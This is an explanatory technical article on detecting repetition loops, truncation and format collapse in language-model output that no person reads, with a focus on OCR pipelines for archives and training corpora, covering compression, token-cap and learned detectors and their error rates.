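# Detecting degenerate model outputs in automated pipelines that no one reads

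## What degenerate output is and why no one notices it

Degenerate output is language model output that is broken as text or as data, regardless of its content. The model repeats one phrase until something stops it, breaks off in the middle, or departs from the format that the next program requires. The problem is older than chatbots, but it matters more today because models transcribe, translate, summarize, write training data and run as agents in pipelines where no person reads the output.

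Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct. Entries 48 to 88 were numbered correctly, but all of them were Volans. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, 7 of 8 runs on this prompt went wrong in the same general way. Anyone who glanced at the list would see the fault, but a program that counted the entries would find 88, as requested.

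### How a model writes and how it stops

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. The text with that token added becomes the input for the next step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other samplers draw at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely candidates. No step evaluates the paragraph as a whole. Raschka, who writes guides to building language models, points out that the decoding loop contains no explicit check for repetition.

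The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the sampler picks it. Since nothing guarantees that the sampler will ever pick it, operators also set a token cap, the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response.

The server's reply includes a field, the finish reason, that records why generation stopped. In Anthropic's API, for example, "end_turn" means the model ended its answer naturally, and "max_tokens" means the answer reached the cap. Many other servers use "stop" and "length" instead.

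Reading the stop reason takes less work than any other check, but it is weak evidence of whether an output is degenerate. "max_tokens" means that the output reached its token limit, which can happen with a loop or with a good answer that needed more space. "end_turn" means only that the sampler picked the end token, and a list like the one above can end by itself at number 88.

### Loops, truncation and format collapse

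A repetition loop is a stretch in which the model repeats the same token, phrase or pattern, usually until something stops it. The first token of the loop is called the onset. Lazaridis and colleagues distinguish tight loops, which repeat the same words exactly, from soft loops like the constellation list, where the frame advances but the content stays the same. The larger Gemma 4 31B produced tight loops. When asked for the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, it could get stuck on a single episode title and repeat the same few tokens until it reached the cap.

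Truncation is output that ends before the content is complete, most often because it reached the token cap. Loops usually end this way, but truncation is a separate fault that can remain after the repetition is gone. Lazaridis and colleagues retrained another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a method designed to suppress loops. The same detector then found no repetition on any of the 181 prompts that had previously produced it, but on 113 of them the model still reached the cap before finishing its answer.

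In format collapse, the output lacks the structure that the next program needs, such as valid JSON (a common text format for data), balanced tags or a verdict that a parser can read. Truncation causes this directly by cutting off the closing bracket. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave two popular open models three prompts that called for JSON, with the developers' recommended settings and a cap of 3,000 tokens. Of the 45 outputs from each model, 12 from Qwen3-4B and 6 from Llama-3.1-8B parsed.

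Output can be validly formatted and still be degenerate. Some tools restrict a model to tokens that keep the JSON valid, but they don't stop the model from repeating the same valid record four hundred times.

The usual remedy for loops, a repetition penalty, can cause format collapse. It lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but program code has to reuse tokens. With a strong penalty, the Gemma 4 E4B model stopped writing Rust's `writeln!` and produced `writable!`, which does not exist. In 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, the output ran to the maximum length while the syntax got steadily worse. A weaker penalty did not damage the code.

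Degenerate output is different from fluent but false text. A list of 88 different constellations, six of them invented, is well formed, and a checker needs some knowledge of astronomy to find the six. It can find 41 entries for Volans from the list alone. Detecting degenerate output can therefore take little computation, but passing such a check is not evidence that the output is accurate.

The text alone does not always show whether an output is degenerate. Song refrains, server logs and tables legitimately repeat text, and sometimes a user wants the same line fifty times. Every check therefore has a false-alarm rate, the share of healthy outputs that it flags.

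### Why a loop keeps going

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues named the problem and reported the first well-known measurements of it. They had GPT-2 Large, then a leading model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human text. They also found that nearly every phrase they tried became more probable each time it was repeated.

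That feedback is the core of the mechanism, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured it directly in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence such as "I love oranges ." a varying number of times, added "I love", and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "oranges". In tests on thousands of sentences with a 750-million-parameter model, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised it almost continuously until it levelled off. Strings of random tokens showed the same effect, so the sentence does not have to make sense.

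With repetition, probability rose fastest for sentences that were already probable, which are the kind greedy decoding produces. Xu and colleagues call this rise the self-reinforcement effect. In the Wikipedia text they used to train the model, about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one directly before them.

The probability that a loop repeats once more is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in that repetition. If each token in a ten-token sentence has probability 0.99, the probability of one more copy is 0.90 and the probability of twenty more is 0.13, so the loop will probably break. If each token has probability 0.9999, the probability of twenty more copies is 0.98. The feedback makes a loop harder to escape by raising its token probabilities in this way.

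Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the chance of leaving the loop at a typical token ranged from about 1 in 400 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 65 million for Gemma-2-9B.

Common sampler settings make the problem worse. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it to prevent degeneration, and it works on ordinary text. With a threshold of 0.95, only 0.36% of their continuations ended in a loop. But in an established loop, the looping token's probability can reach 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the sampler then cannot choose any other token, so it has no chance of leaving the loop.

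Chen and Wang call this a lock. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their test passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions they measured. However, locks don't fully explain looping. With no tokens discarded, 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped to the cap, compared with 59 under the default settings. A very small chance of escaping a loop makes little difference within 3,000 tokens.

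The same repeated text can also have different causes inside the network. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that arose spontaneously after a human-written opening with loops they induced by putting the repeated phrase into the prompt twice. The output was identical, but the model gave the spontaneous loops high probability from the first round, while its confidence in the induced ones started low and grew over several rounds. The two kinds also relied on partly different attention heads (the components that relate tokens to earlier ones). In both cases, the probabilities rose and the model's uncertainty about the next token fell as the rounds went by. The different causes make it harder to find a single repair, but they matter less for detection because both kinds of loop show this same pattern.

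Researchers have long disagreed about why models have this tendency. Holtzman and colleagues attributed much of it to searching for the most probable text, because people do not write by choosing the most predictable next word. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective, which rewards a model only for assigning high probability to the next token of existing text. They objected that changing the sampler leaves the model's bad probabilities in place. In their greedy continuations, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The share fell when they added a training term that lowers the probability of tokens already used.

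Researchers disagree about whether repetitive output comes from the training text or the trained weights. One side holds that repetition in the corpus produces repetition in the output. The other points to the weights, where Lazaridis and colleagues cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 test outputs by editing a small number of components. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, surveyed 17 models and found that families of similar size trained on the same text still differ in whether they settle on one self-repeating token. This comparison cannot refute experiments that change the training text, however. The two sides may be describing one process, since Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that repeated word pairs in the training text strongly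 affect whether a model forms induction heads, the attention heads usually credited with copying.

### Measuring repetition

The most common measure is what the following sections call the repetition score. It is the share of a text's n-grams that repeat earlier ones:

repetition score = 1 − (distinct n-grams ÷ all n-grams)

Suppose a phrase of five different tokens is repeated 20 times. The text has 100 tokens and 97 four-grams, because the last four-gram starts at token 97. Only 5 of them are distinct, one starting at each token of the phrase, so the score is 1 − 5/97, or about 0.95. If the phrase occurs only twice, 5 of the 7 four-grams are distinct and the score is about 0.29.

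*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of alarms for model failures, credits Welleck and colleagues with this family of measures. The length of the n-gram can vary. *REER-PT* (2026), a paper on data for training new models, applies the same formula to runs of 13 words, which are long enough that stock phrases have little effect on the score.

The score misses the loop in the constellation list. If each number, full stop, name and semicolon counts as one token, every four-gram in "48. Volans; 49. Volans;" contains a new number, so no four-gram repeats and the looped stretch scores 0. With the numbers removed, it scores about 0.98. Real tokenizers may split numbers into digits, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Lazaridis and colleagues got around this by deleting list markers and then looking for four or more consecutive lines with the same content. Their detector,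 which also looks for exact repeats at the end of the text, found 82% of the loops that a human reader marked in a sample of 81 outputs, and 88% of its alarms were correct.

A check that averages over the full output can also miss a loop at the end of a long text, even one that any reader would notice. When the 100-token loop from the worked example follows 2,000 tokens of unrepetitive text, the score for the whole drops from 0.95 to about 0.04. It is better to score the end of the text separately, or to score the text in windows.

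The compression ratio measures the same property without counting tokens. It is the compressed size of a text divided by its original size, so a lower value means more repetition, though some tools invert the ratio. A program such as gzip replaces repeated text with a short pointer to the earlier copy. Ordinary prose contains few long repeats. In the samples of *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human text had a ratio of 0.541 and machine text 0.587. By contrast, a text made of one 30-character sentence repeated a hundred times shrinks to less than a twentieth of its original size. The ratio also works better on the constellation list, since each entry is identical to the previous one except for the number. Short texts compress poorly whatever their quality because they contain little earlier text to point back to, so a threshold tuned on long documents does not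 transfer to short ones.

### Why perplexity filters miss loops

Token probability, the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, seems like a natural third measure. People usually report it as perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 12 means the mean probability was 1/12, the same as in a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Builders of training sets often discard documents with high perplexity because they reasonably assume that garbled text is improbable.

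Loops are the exception because they have low perplexity. From the second or third copy onwards, the model can predict every token from the earlier copies, so perplexity falls as the loop continues. In Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, nearly three quarters of the greedy continuations looped, and the greedy continuations had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human text. A filter that discards high-perplexity text keeps the loops and ranks them above human writing.

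Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, found the same thing while looking for passages that models copy from their training data. Degenerate stretches of output had "surprisingly low" perplexity, even when they scored a stretch without the text before it. They concluded that perplexity alone does not detect degeneration.

Adding a lower limit on perplexity, to discard suspiciously predictable text as well, would remove some loops but also a good deal of healthy text. The highly predictable passages that Wuhrmann and colleagues collected included familiar phrases, some of them legal disclaimers and licensing terms. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how often text loops. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable, produced text with a perplexity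 of 1.48, practically the same as greedy decoding. Only 28.94% of the beam search text ended in a loop, compared with 73.66% for greedy decoding. Two batches with practically the same perplexity can thus differ in their rate of looping by a factor of two and a half.

### How often it happens

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) provides the broadest recent count. Kwon and Zou sampled 256,000 texts from 16 open models, each text capped at 4,096 tokens. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. By that definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 10.3% for Alibaba's Qwen models. More than 96% of the loops continued to the token cap.

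Kwon and Zou's figures do not transfer to everyday use because their setting is unusual. Their prompts were fragments without a topic, such as "Actually,". They also left out the chat template, the set of markers that tells a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. When they restored the template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted, which left little room for a loop. Without the template, a model may never reach a point where the end token is likely. In one loop from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, two parties endlessly thanked each other and wished each other a fantastic day. Raschka lists a missing or wrong template marker among the causes of this behaviour, so a misconfigured pipeline can accidentally create conditions similar to the experiment's.

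The rate on ordinary prompts depends heavily on the task. With default settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's prose and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On tasks that required structured output, such as tables, logs and JSON, the rates rose to 21% and 16%, and they ranged from 1% to 34% on three other models. This is a problem for automated pipelines, which usually need structured output.

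Hard problems can also lead to degenerate output, especially in reasoning models, where uncertainty about the next step is one trigger. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reports that an early version of the company's small model LFM2.5-2.6B looped on 10.2% of difficult mathematics and coding prompts, and that targeted training reduced this to 1.4%.

These counts use different definitions of a loop, and none covers the large commercial models, so they cannot be combined into a general rate. But even at DeepSeek's rate of 1.9%, a pipeline that processed a million documents would store 19,000 looped ones. Spot checks of the opening lines would find few of them. In Kwon and Zou's sample, loops from a Qwen model began, on average, after 6,314 characters, or several pages, of coherent text.

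### What changes when no one reads

A loop in a chat window is a nuisance, but the user stops it and asks again. The user handles the error even if the system has no special design for catching it.

When no user reads a model's reply, it goes straight to a program, which processes it as normal. Anthropic's developer guide *Stop reasons and fallback* says that every successful response includes a finish reason, whereas an error means that processing the request failed. An answer cut off at the token limit counts as a success, so code that handles errors but never reads the finish reason will pass on the incomplete answer without a warning.

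A database field accepts any string, including degenerate output. A parser raises an error on a missing bracket, which makes format collapse the easiest of the three failures to notice, but programmers often catch that error and substitute an empty value so that one bad item does not halt the whole job. Valid JSON that repeats the same record four hundred times parses without an error. If the text is headed for a training set, a perplexity filter may check it, but the filter will give a loop a good score and let it through.

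Engineers call this a silent failure. It raises no error, so later steps treat the output as good. The pipeline would add the 41 entries for Volans to the table below the 47 earlier ones, and the job log would show 88 constellations and no errors.

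## Scanned pages turned into text for archives and training data

Libraries and AI companies run some of the largest pipelines whose output no one reads. These pipelines convert images of pages into text, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Increasingly, they do this with vision-language models, which are language models that take images as well as text.

These models can loop even on a blank page. Given one from an 1881 Russian entomology journal, the model OvisOCR2 wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." 1,490 times, with the last repetition cut off when it reached its cap of 16,384 tokens. The example comes from van Strien's *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (2026), which used outputs from the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*. The leaderboard compares models on 2,165 pages from six old natural history volumes (BHL is the Biodiversity Heritage Library,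 a digital archive). Of the 26 models, 19 looped on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6% of them.

### Why models loop on pages

Older OCR engines such as Tesseract go through a page line by line and classify the characters they detect. If they detect none, they output nothing, or a few stray letters where the paper has specks. A vision-language model generates its transcription one token at a time, based on both the image and the text so far. The image almost entirely determines the next word on a clear page, but on a blank or faded one the model relies mostly on the text so far and can get stuck in a loop, because each repetition makes another more likely.

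Gaps in training data can make a model more likely to invent text. olmOCR, the Allen Institute for AI's open system for converting PDFs, invented text on blank pages. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, traced this to a bug in the program that loaded the training data. The program had skipped every blank page, so the model had never seen a page for which the right answer was no text. After they fixed the bug and retrained the model, its overall score on their benchmark stayed at 78.5, so anyone who watched only that score would not have noticed the problem or the fix.

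Barely legible text has a similar effect. *Hawkeye* (2026) tests models on video frames with lettering at most 20 pixels high. A 4-billion-parameter open model looped on 14.3% of these frames, and on 7.2% after training on hard-to-read text. Commercial models rarely looped but often returned nothing, as GPT-5 did on 14.5% of frames. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) found the same contrast at lower rates. When models corrected Tesseract's readings of Urdu handwriting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped on 3.37% of outputs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never looped, but each returned one empty answer in 2,465. Empty outputs are easy to detect, but a pipeline that expects blank pages may process them as blank pages.

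Repeated punctuation on a scanned page can start a loop in the model's output. On historical documents from Uruguay, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often transcribed correctly at first and then collapsed where the page had a long row of dots or other repeated punctuation. In 2024, a user of OpenAI's forum described the same problem in *Bug sending prompt to gtp4o using the API, not in the browser*. The scanned page had a short row of dashes after a sum of money, and GPT-4o produced thousands of dashes. A likely reason is that such a row supplies the first copies of the pattern, and nothing in the text so far shows where it should end.

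Failure rates also vary with the language of the page. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), the small model Gemma4-E2B failed on 0.1% of documents in one language and 29.6% in another, mostly by looping. A loop rate measured on English books is therefore a poor guide to the rate in an archive in another language.

### Why no one reads the result

A contributor to the Biodiversity Heritage Library's forum tried a new OCR model on a single page and suggested, in *What new OCR tools can offer BHL*, that such tools could make large parts of the library searchable. If a model gets stuck repeating text instead of transcribing a page, its output lacks the words readers would search for, so the page never appears in their results and no one reports it.

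Builders of training corpora have even less reason to look at the converted pages. In *olmOCR*, Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) estimate that PDFs could provide trillions of tokens of new training text, and they drew their sample from a collection of 240 million PDFs. Their system converts a million pages for about $190, compared with $6,240 for GPT-4o at its discounted batch price. Looking at each of those million pages for one second would take 278 hours.

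### Three checks for stored text

The finish reason would show which pages reached the cap, but often only the text is available, because a vendor delivered nothing else or a script discarded the rest of the server's reply. Van Strien's three checks are for this situation.

The first check needs a batch of outputs from the same run, but not the value of the token cap. It finds the highest token count in the batch and, if two or more pages share it, treats that count as the cap and flags those pages. This works because pages that hit the cap all stop at the same count, while healthy pages vary in length and rarely tie for the longest. On 20 leaderboard runs, with token counts from the server, the check found all 768 capped pages and flagged no others.

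Those runs had seven different caps, from 4,096 to 16,384. Two of them were the space the prompt had left in the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once) rather than settings. The check found these as easily as the others because it doesn't rely on a particular number. It needs at least two capped pages, and it will mistake two healthy pages for capped ones if they tie for longest. It can also miss capped pages when the cap depends on the prompt and prompts differ in length, since the pages then stop at different counts.

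If the server's token counts are gone, someone has to recount with the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The recount can be slightly off, so Van Strien flagged any page within 8 tokens of the maximum. In the 19 runs for which he had a tokenizer, this check found 719 of 749 capped pages and again raised no false flags.

The second check is for a single output whose token cap is known. It counts the tokens and flags the page if the count is within 8 of the cap. With this margin, van Strien found all 84 looped pages from the model dots.ocr, but he missed 9 of them when he required the count to match the cap exactly. Across the 19 runs, the check found 721 of 749 looped pages (96%) with no false flags. Checking 2,165 pages took about a third of a second on a laptop.

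The misses were extreme loops, such as one character repeated thousands of times. A model can write a row of dots one dot at a time, even though many tokenizers have single tokens for several dots. Retokenizing the text then gives a lower count than the number of tokens the model generated, so a page that hit the cap seems to end well below it.

The cap that a run used is hard to find in a model's published files. Van Strien collected every limit he could find in the configuration files and documentation of 70 OCR models. None of the limits in the configuration files matched the cap that a run had used, and the documentation gave the right number for only 7 of 19 runs. Small values in example code, such as 512, produced false flags.

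The third check needs only the text. For outputs of at least 3,000 characters, it compresses the last 500 with zlib, a standard compression library, and flags the page if the compression ratio is below 0.3. On the blank entomology page, the last 500 characters shrank to 58 bytes, a ratio of 0.116. The sentence and its line breaks take up 46 bytes by themselves, so the repeats added almost nothing to the compressed size.

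The check covers the end of the output because good text before a loop can hide the loop, as it can with the repetition score. Suppose a page has 3,000 characters of good text, which compress to about half their size, followed by a 3,000-character loop, which compresses to almost nothing. The whole output has a ratio of about 0.25, but its last 500 characters have a ratio near 0.1. *LightOnOCR* (2026) counts loops by compressing the whole output and flagging ratios below 0.13, which would miss this page.

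A 500-character window can also miss long repeated passages. If a model repeats a 300-character paragraph, the window contains less than two copies, and the first copy alone probably keeps the ratio above 0.3.

### How far to trust a flag

On the leaderboard data, the compression check found 736 of 749 loops and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal pages. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 93.5% (736 of 787). Van Strien calls this result optimistic because he chose the thresholds on the same data, and he ran two harder tests.

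| Test of the compression check | Loops found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds chosen on the same outputs | 736 of 749 | 51 | 93.5% |
| Thresholds chosen without the model under test | 99.6% | 143 | about 84% |
| Second set: books, an encyclopaedia, typescript | 392 of 412 | 75 | about 84% |

On the second set the false-alarm rate was about 1%, eight times the leaderboard's 0.13%. Precision stayed fairly high only because loops were common there, at 5.4% of outputs. If one page in 200 looped, the same error rates would mean that only about 32% of flagged pages actually contained loops. Anyone who plans to delete flagged pages automatically should first estimate how often their own model loops.

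Of the 12 false flags Van Strien read on the second set, 11 were tables with padding or rows of empty cells. Indexes and contents pages were also wrongly flagged because of their dot leaders, the rows of dots that connect an entry to its page number. DeepSeek-OCR-2 correctly transcribed an index page from a 1907 book on British birds and stopped by itself after 1,490 of a possible 4,096 tokens. The check still flagged the page because dots and spaces made up 76% of the last 500 bytes, which compressed to a ratio of 0.228.

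Counting loops cause the opposite error and go undetected, because the changing number keeps the ratio above the threshold. One such output ran "779. S / 780. E / 781. S" and so on. A changing number also hid the constellation list from the repetition score.

### Cut-off pages that are not loops

The token checks find all pages that reached the cap, whether or not the model was looping. On the leaderboard, nearly all of these were loops because the caps were far above the length of a real page. But in historical newspapers, 190 pages reached a cap of 16,384 tokens, and fewer than half were loops. The rest were so densely printed that their text did not fit under the cap. Tables of numbers were also too long to fit under a cap of 4,096 tokens.

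The two faults need different repairs. A looped page needs a retry or another model, and a cut-off page needs a higher cap. Raising the cap for a loop merely buys more foxes. Together, a token check and the compression check can separate most cases:

| Reached the cap? | Ending compresses well? | Most likely explanation | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Loop | Retry, or use another model |
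| Yes | No | Dense page cut off, or a counting loop | Look for runaway numbering, then raise the cap |
| No | Yes | Healthy table or index, or a loop that ended by itself | Keep it if the page is a table or index |
| No | No | Neither fault | Keep |

The index of British birds belongs in the third row, and its token count would have shown that the output was legitimate. Each check also catches some failures that the other misses. Compression can catch a row of ten thousand dots, which compresses extremely well but can have a misleading token count, and the token count can catch a counting loop, which compresses poorly but runs to the token cap.

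Neither check catches a model that invents text and then stops. Three other models on the leaderboard also wrote the fox sentence for a blank page, but only once. Their output is well formed, and only checking it against the page image reveals the error.

### Alarms inside the pipeline

A pipeline that runs the model itself can check the model's internal scores as well as its text. *Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) used these scores to detect loops in an early Meta model, also called Nougat, for converting scientific papers. The model looped on 1.5% of its test pages. It looped more often on unfamiliar kinds of documents, and immediately on languages in non-Latin scripts. Searching for identical text was not enough, because some loops alternated between two sentences with small changes, and the model sometimes numbered its own repetitions in reference lists.

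Their test took the highest logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) at each token and calculated its variance within a sliding window of 15 tokens. In a loop, the scores settle into a steady pattern, so every window has about the same variance. They then measured how much the window variances varied between a given point and the end of the text. If the result fell below 6.75 and stayed there, they classified the output as a loop. A later section covers a version that used only the last 200 tokens and could stop a loop during generation.

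Blecher and colleagues noticed that loops usually followed a mistake, so during training they replaced randomly chosen tokens with wrong ones, which taught the model to carry on after an error. This reduced failed pages by 32% on unfamiliar kinds of documents.

Poznanski and colleagues describe endless repetition as the most common failure they saw while developing the first olmOCR. Its pipeline had no special detector for this. The model wrote each page as a JSON object, and a loop normally breaks the JSON because the model never reaches the closing quotation mark. The pipeline treated a page as failed if the output did not match the expected structure or exceeded the model's context window.

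The pipeline then retried the page at a higher temperature, which makes a sampler choose less likely tokens more often and so made repetition less likely. Poznanski and colleagues report raising it from 0.1 up to 0.8. Each retry could also include a different sample of the text and position data that the pipeline extracts from the PDF to help the model. If a page kept failing, the pipeline used the text stored in the PDF. Plain scans, unlike born-digital PDFs, have no such text, so this fallback can leave gaps on the old and damaged pages where loops are most likely.

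In olmOCR 2, Poznanski and colleagues replaced JSON with YAML, a data format that doesn't require the model to close quotation marks and brackets. Retries became much rarer. They guess that this is because the model no longer has to keep track of open quotation marks and can stop at the end of the page. They had also seen more loops with JSON, so JSON may have caused some of the loops that it made easy to detect.

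With YAML output, a missing bracket no longer reveals a loop, so the pipeline checks for a missing end-of-sequence token instead. It starts at a temperature of 0.1, which gives the most accurate text but the most loops, and raises the temperature by 0.1 after each failure, up to 0.8. The first release used 0.8 for every page. Changing the temperature schedule alone raised the benchmark score from 68.2 to 72.8. The token check still misses loops that end by themselves, because those outputs have an end-of-sequence token.

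### What loops cost the server

Both versions of olmOCR let a loop run to its limit before handling it, which Poznanski and colleagues note uses a lot of memory. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured how much time loops add to a job. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one graphics card, with up to 30 pages in progress at once and a cap of 8,192 tokens, and recorded when each request began and ended. They counted a request as a loop if it reached the cap and a person saw words repeating at the end. They then estimated how long each job would have taken if every loop had lasted only as long as an average healthy page.

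| Set of pages | Observed time | Estimated time without loops | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 11.2 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 4% |
| 3 | 7.3 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 42% |

The third figure, 42%, mostly reflects a small batch that happened to end with only loops running. All its healthy pages were done nearly three minutes before the job ended, and a server with a constant queue would have used that time to start other pages.

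Loops also seem to slow down other pages being processed at the same time. Each response holds memory for all its tokens until it ends, so a very long one leaves room for fewer others. While a loop was running well past normal length, the average healthy request took at least 15% longer, and 71% longer in the second set. Some of that delay may have another cause, such as several difficult pages arriving together.

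### Training a model not to loop

Cardoso and colleagues also used loops as training material. They first fine-tuned OCR models on correct transcriptions of documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. A judge model (a language model used to grade others) scored five candidate transcriptions of each page, four from models and one reference. The researchers selected 49,170 pairs from the results, keeping looped outputs as rejected answers wherever they could.

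Loop rates fell for all five models tested. The benchmark has only 496 pages, so the percentages are less precise than they look. Nanonets-OCR2-3B had the largest proportional reduction, from 1.61% to 0.20%, but that is a drop from eight pages to one. For olmOCR-2-7B, the paper gives the final rate as 0.40% in one table and 0.60% in another, a difference of one page. The result for Gemma 3 4B is stronger evidence because its count fell from 80 pages to 20.

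Fine-tuning on good transcriptions can make loops more common. In *Typhoon OCR 2*, Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026) adapted a 2-billion-parameter model to Thai. Fine-tuning greatly improved its Thai, but the average number of looping pages on a 320-page benchmark rose from 3.0 to 10.3. One of Cardoso and colleagues' five models also looped more after fine-tuning, although the other four looped less.

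Nonesung and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives a reward for each. An answer that reached the token cap without an end token got zero, even if it had transcribed part of the page correctly. The average number of pages with loops fell to 2.3. A smaller model improved less, from 12.8 pages to 8.5. LightOnOCR's developers also penalized repetition during reinforcement learning, and their model's loop rate fell from 1.14% to 0.50%, or from about 16 pages to 7 on a 1,403-page benchmark.

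Because the cap is only a stand-in for looping, Nonesung and colleagues examined the text itself in their evaluation. They counted a page as looping if it met any of these conditions:

- one line accounted for more than half of at least 30 non-empty lines
- a phrase of 6 to 80 characters occurred at least 15 times in a row
- an output of more than 3,000 bytes compressed to less than 8% of its size

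A threshold makes sense only for the length of text it was set for, so the 8% threshold and van Strien's 30% do not contradict each other. In a 500-character window, even the fox loop only gets down to 11.6%, because the first copy takes up so much of the space.

Even this detector missed one kind of failure, the omission of a page's text. After fine-tuning, the Thai model returned only the page number for one photographed textbook page, though it transcribed the text after reinforcement learning.

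### A trained detector for a training corpus

Training removes only some loops, so corpus builders have to filter out the rest. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the most detailed public account of such a filter. Reflection is an AI company, and Beam is its first model with freely downloadable weights. PDFs made up a large part of Beam's training text, and the team saw the OCR model loop on blank, degraded, and very full pages.

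Their repetition detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest trained classifiers. It multiplies each measurement of a page by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights depend on what kind of content dominates the page, so repetition in a table can count differently from repetition in running text. The report lists these measurements, with the number of core inputs in brackets:

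| Signal family | Computed measure | Decision role |
|---|---|---|
| Compressibility (1) | Lowest compression ratio among endings of the text | Logistic input, and a compression rule of its own |
| Repeated substrings (1) | Longest repeated stretch as a share of the text, with digits masked; first 16,000 characters only | Logistic input |
| Consecutive repetition (3) | Longest runs of identical lines, words and table cells | Logistic inputs |
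| Row repetition (2) | Share of the most common row; share of rows that repeat others | Logistic inputs |
| Token n-grams (2) | Share of the text taken up by the most common two-word and four-word phrases | Logistic inputs |
| Counter templates (extension) | Longest run of matching lines, and share of repeated lines, with counters masked | Extra logistic inputs, if switched on |
| Counting progressions (extension) | Longest run of numbers with the same prefix and a constant step; share of text in long runs | Separate rule for run length; the share is only stored |

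Several of these address faults in the simpler checks. The detector tries endings of various lengths and keeps the lowest ratio, so it is less likely to miss a repeated paragraph that is too long for a short window. Masking the digits makes the two entries in "48. Volans; 49. Volans" identical. The last family checks directly for runaway numbering, which also covers counting loops in which the text after the number changes.

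Loops are so rare that a random sample of a few thousand pages would contain only a handful, too few to estimate how many the detector misses. The team therefore sampled risky pages more heavily, then corrected for this by weighting each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, if they picked one risky page in 10 and one ordinary page in 10,000, each risky page in the sample would count as 10 pages and each ordinary page as 10,000.

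This makes the estimates representative, but a single mistake on an ordinary page can move them a long way. In the example, 200 loops found among risky pages would stand for 2,000 pages. One missed loop among the ordinary pages would stand for 10,000 and push the estimated recall (the share of loops found) down to 17%. How firm the published figures are thus depends on how many ordinary pages the team labelled, and the report doesn't give that number with its results:

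| Measure | Repetition detector | Blank-page filter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Recall | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Severe-case recall | 99.3% | not given |
| Clean-page FPR | 0.06% | 0.06% |

FPR is the false-positive rate, here the share of clean pages that the detector flags. The repetition figures imply that about 0.55% of the pages loop, or roughly one in 180, assuming that all the false flags fall on clean pages. In a million pages, the detector would remove about 5,100 looping pages, miss about 440 and discard some 600 clean ones. At the same loop rate, van Strien's compression check would discard more than 10,000 clean pages, based on its error rates from the second set. The two tests used different documents, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the extra measurements are worthwhile.

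The last column of the table describes a filter for blank and badly faded pages. It examines the image rather than the transcription, measuring contrast and checking for shapes that resemble printed characters. This catches cases where a model writes one plausible sentence for a page with no readable text, which no text check can detect.

### What a corpus loses when false flags fall on tables

An average false-alarm rate can hide a serious loss in one kind of page. If 11 in 12 of van Strien's 75 false flags on the second set were tables, as in the sample he read, the check wrongly flagged about 69 tables. He does not say how many tables the set contains. If they made up 6% of pages, as in olmOCR's sample of web PDFs, there would be about 430 healthy tables. The check would then have wrongly flagged 16% of them, compared with an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

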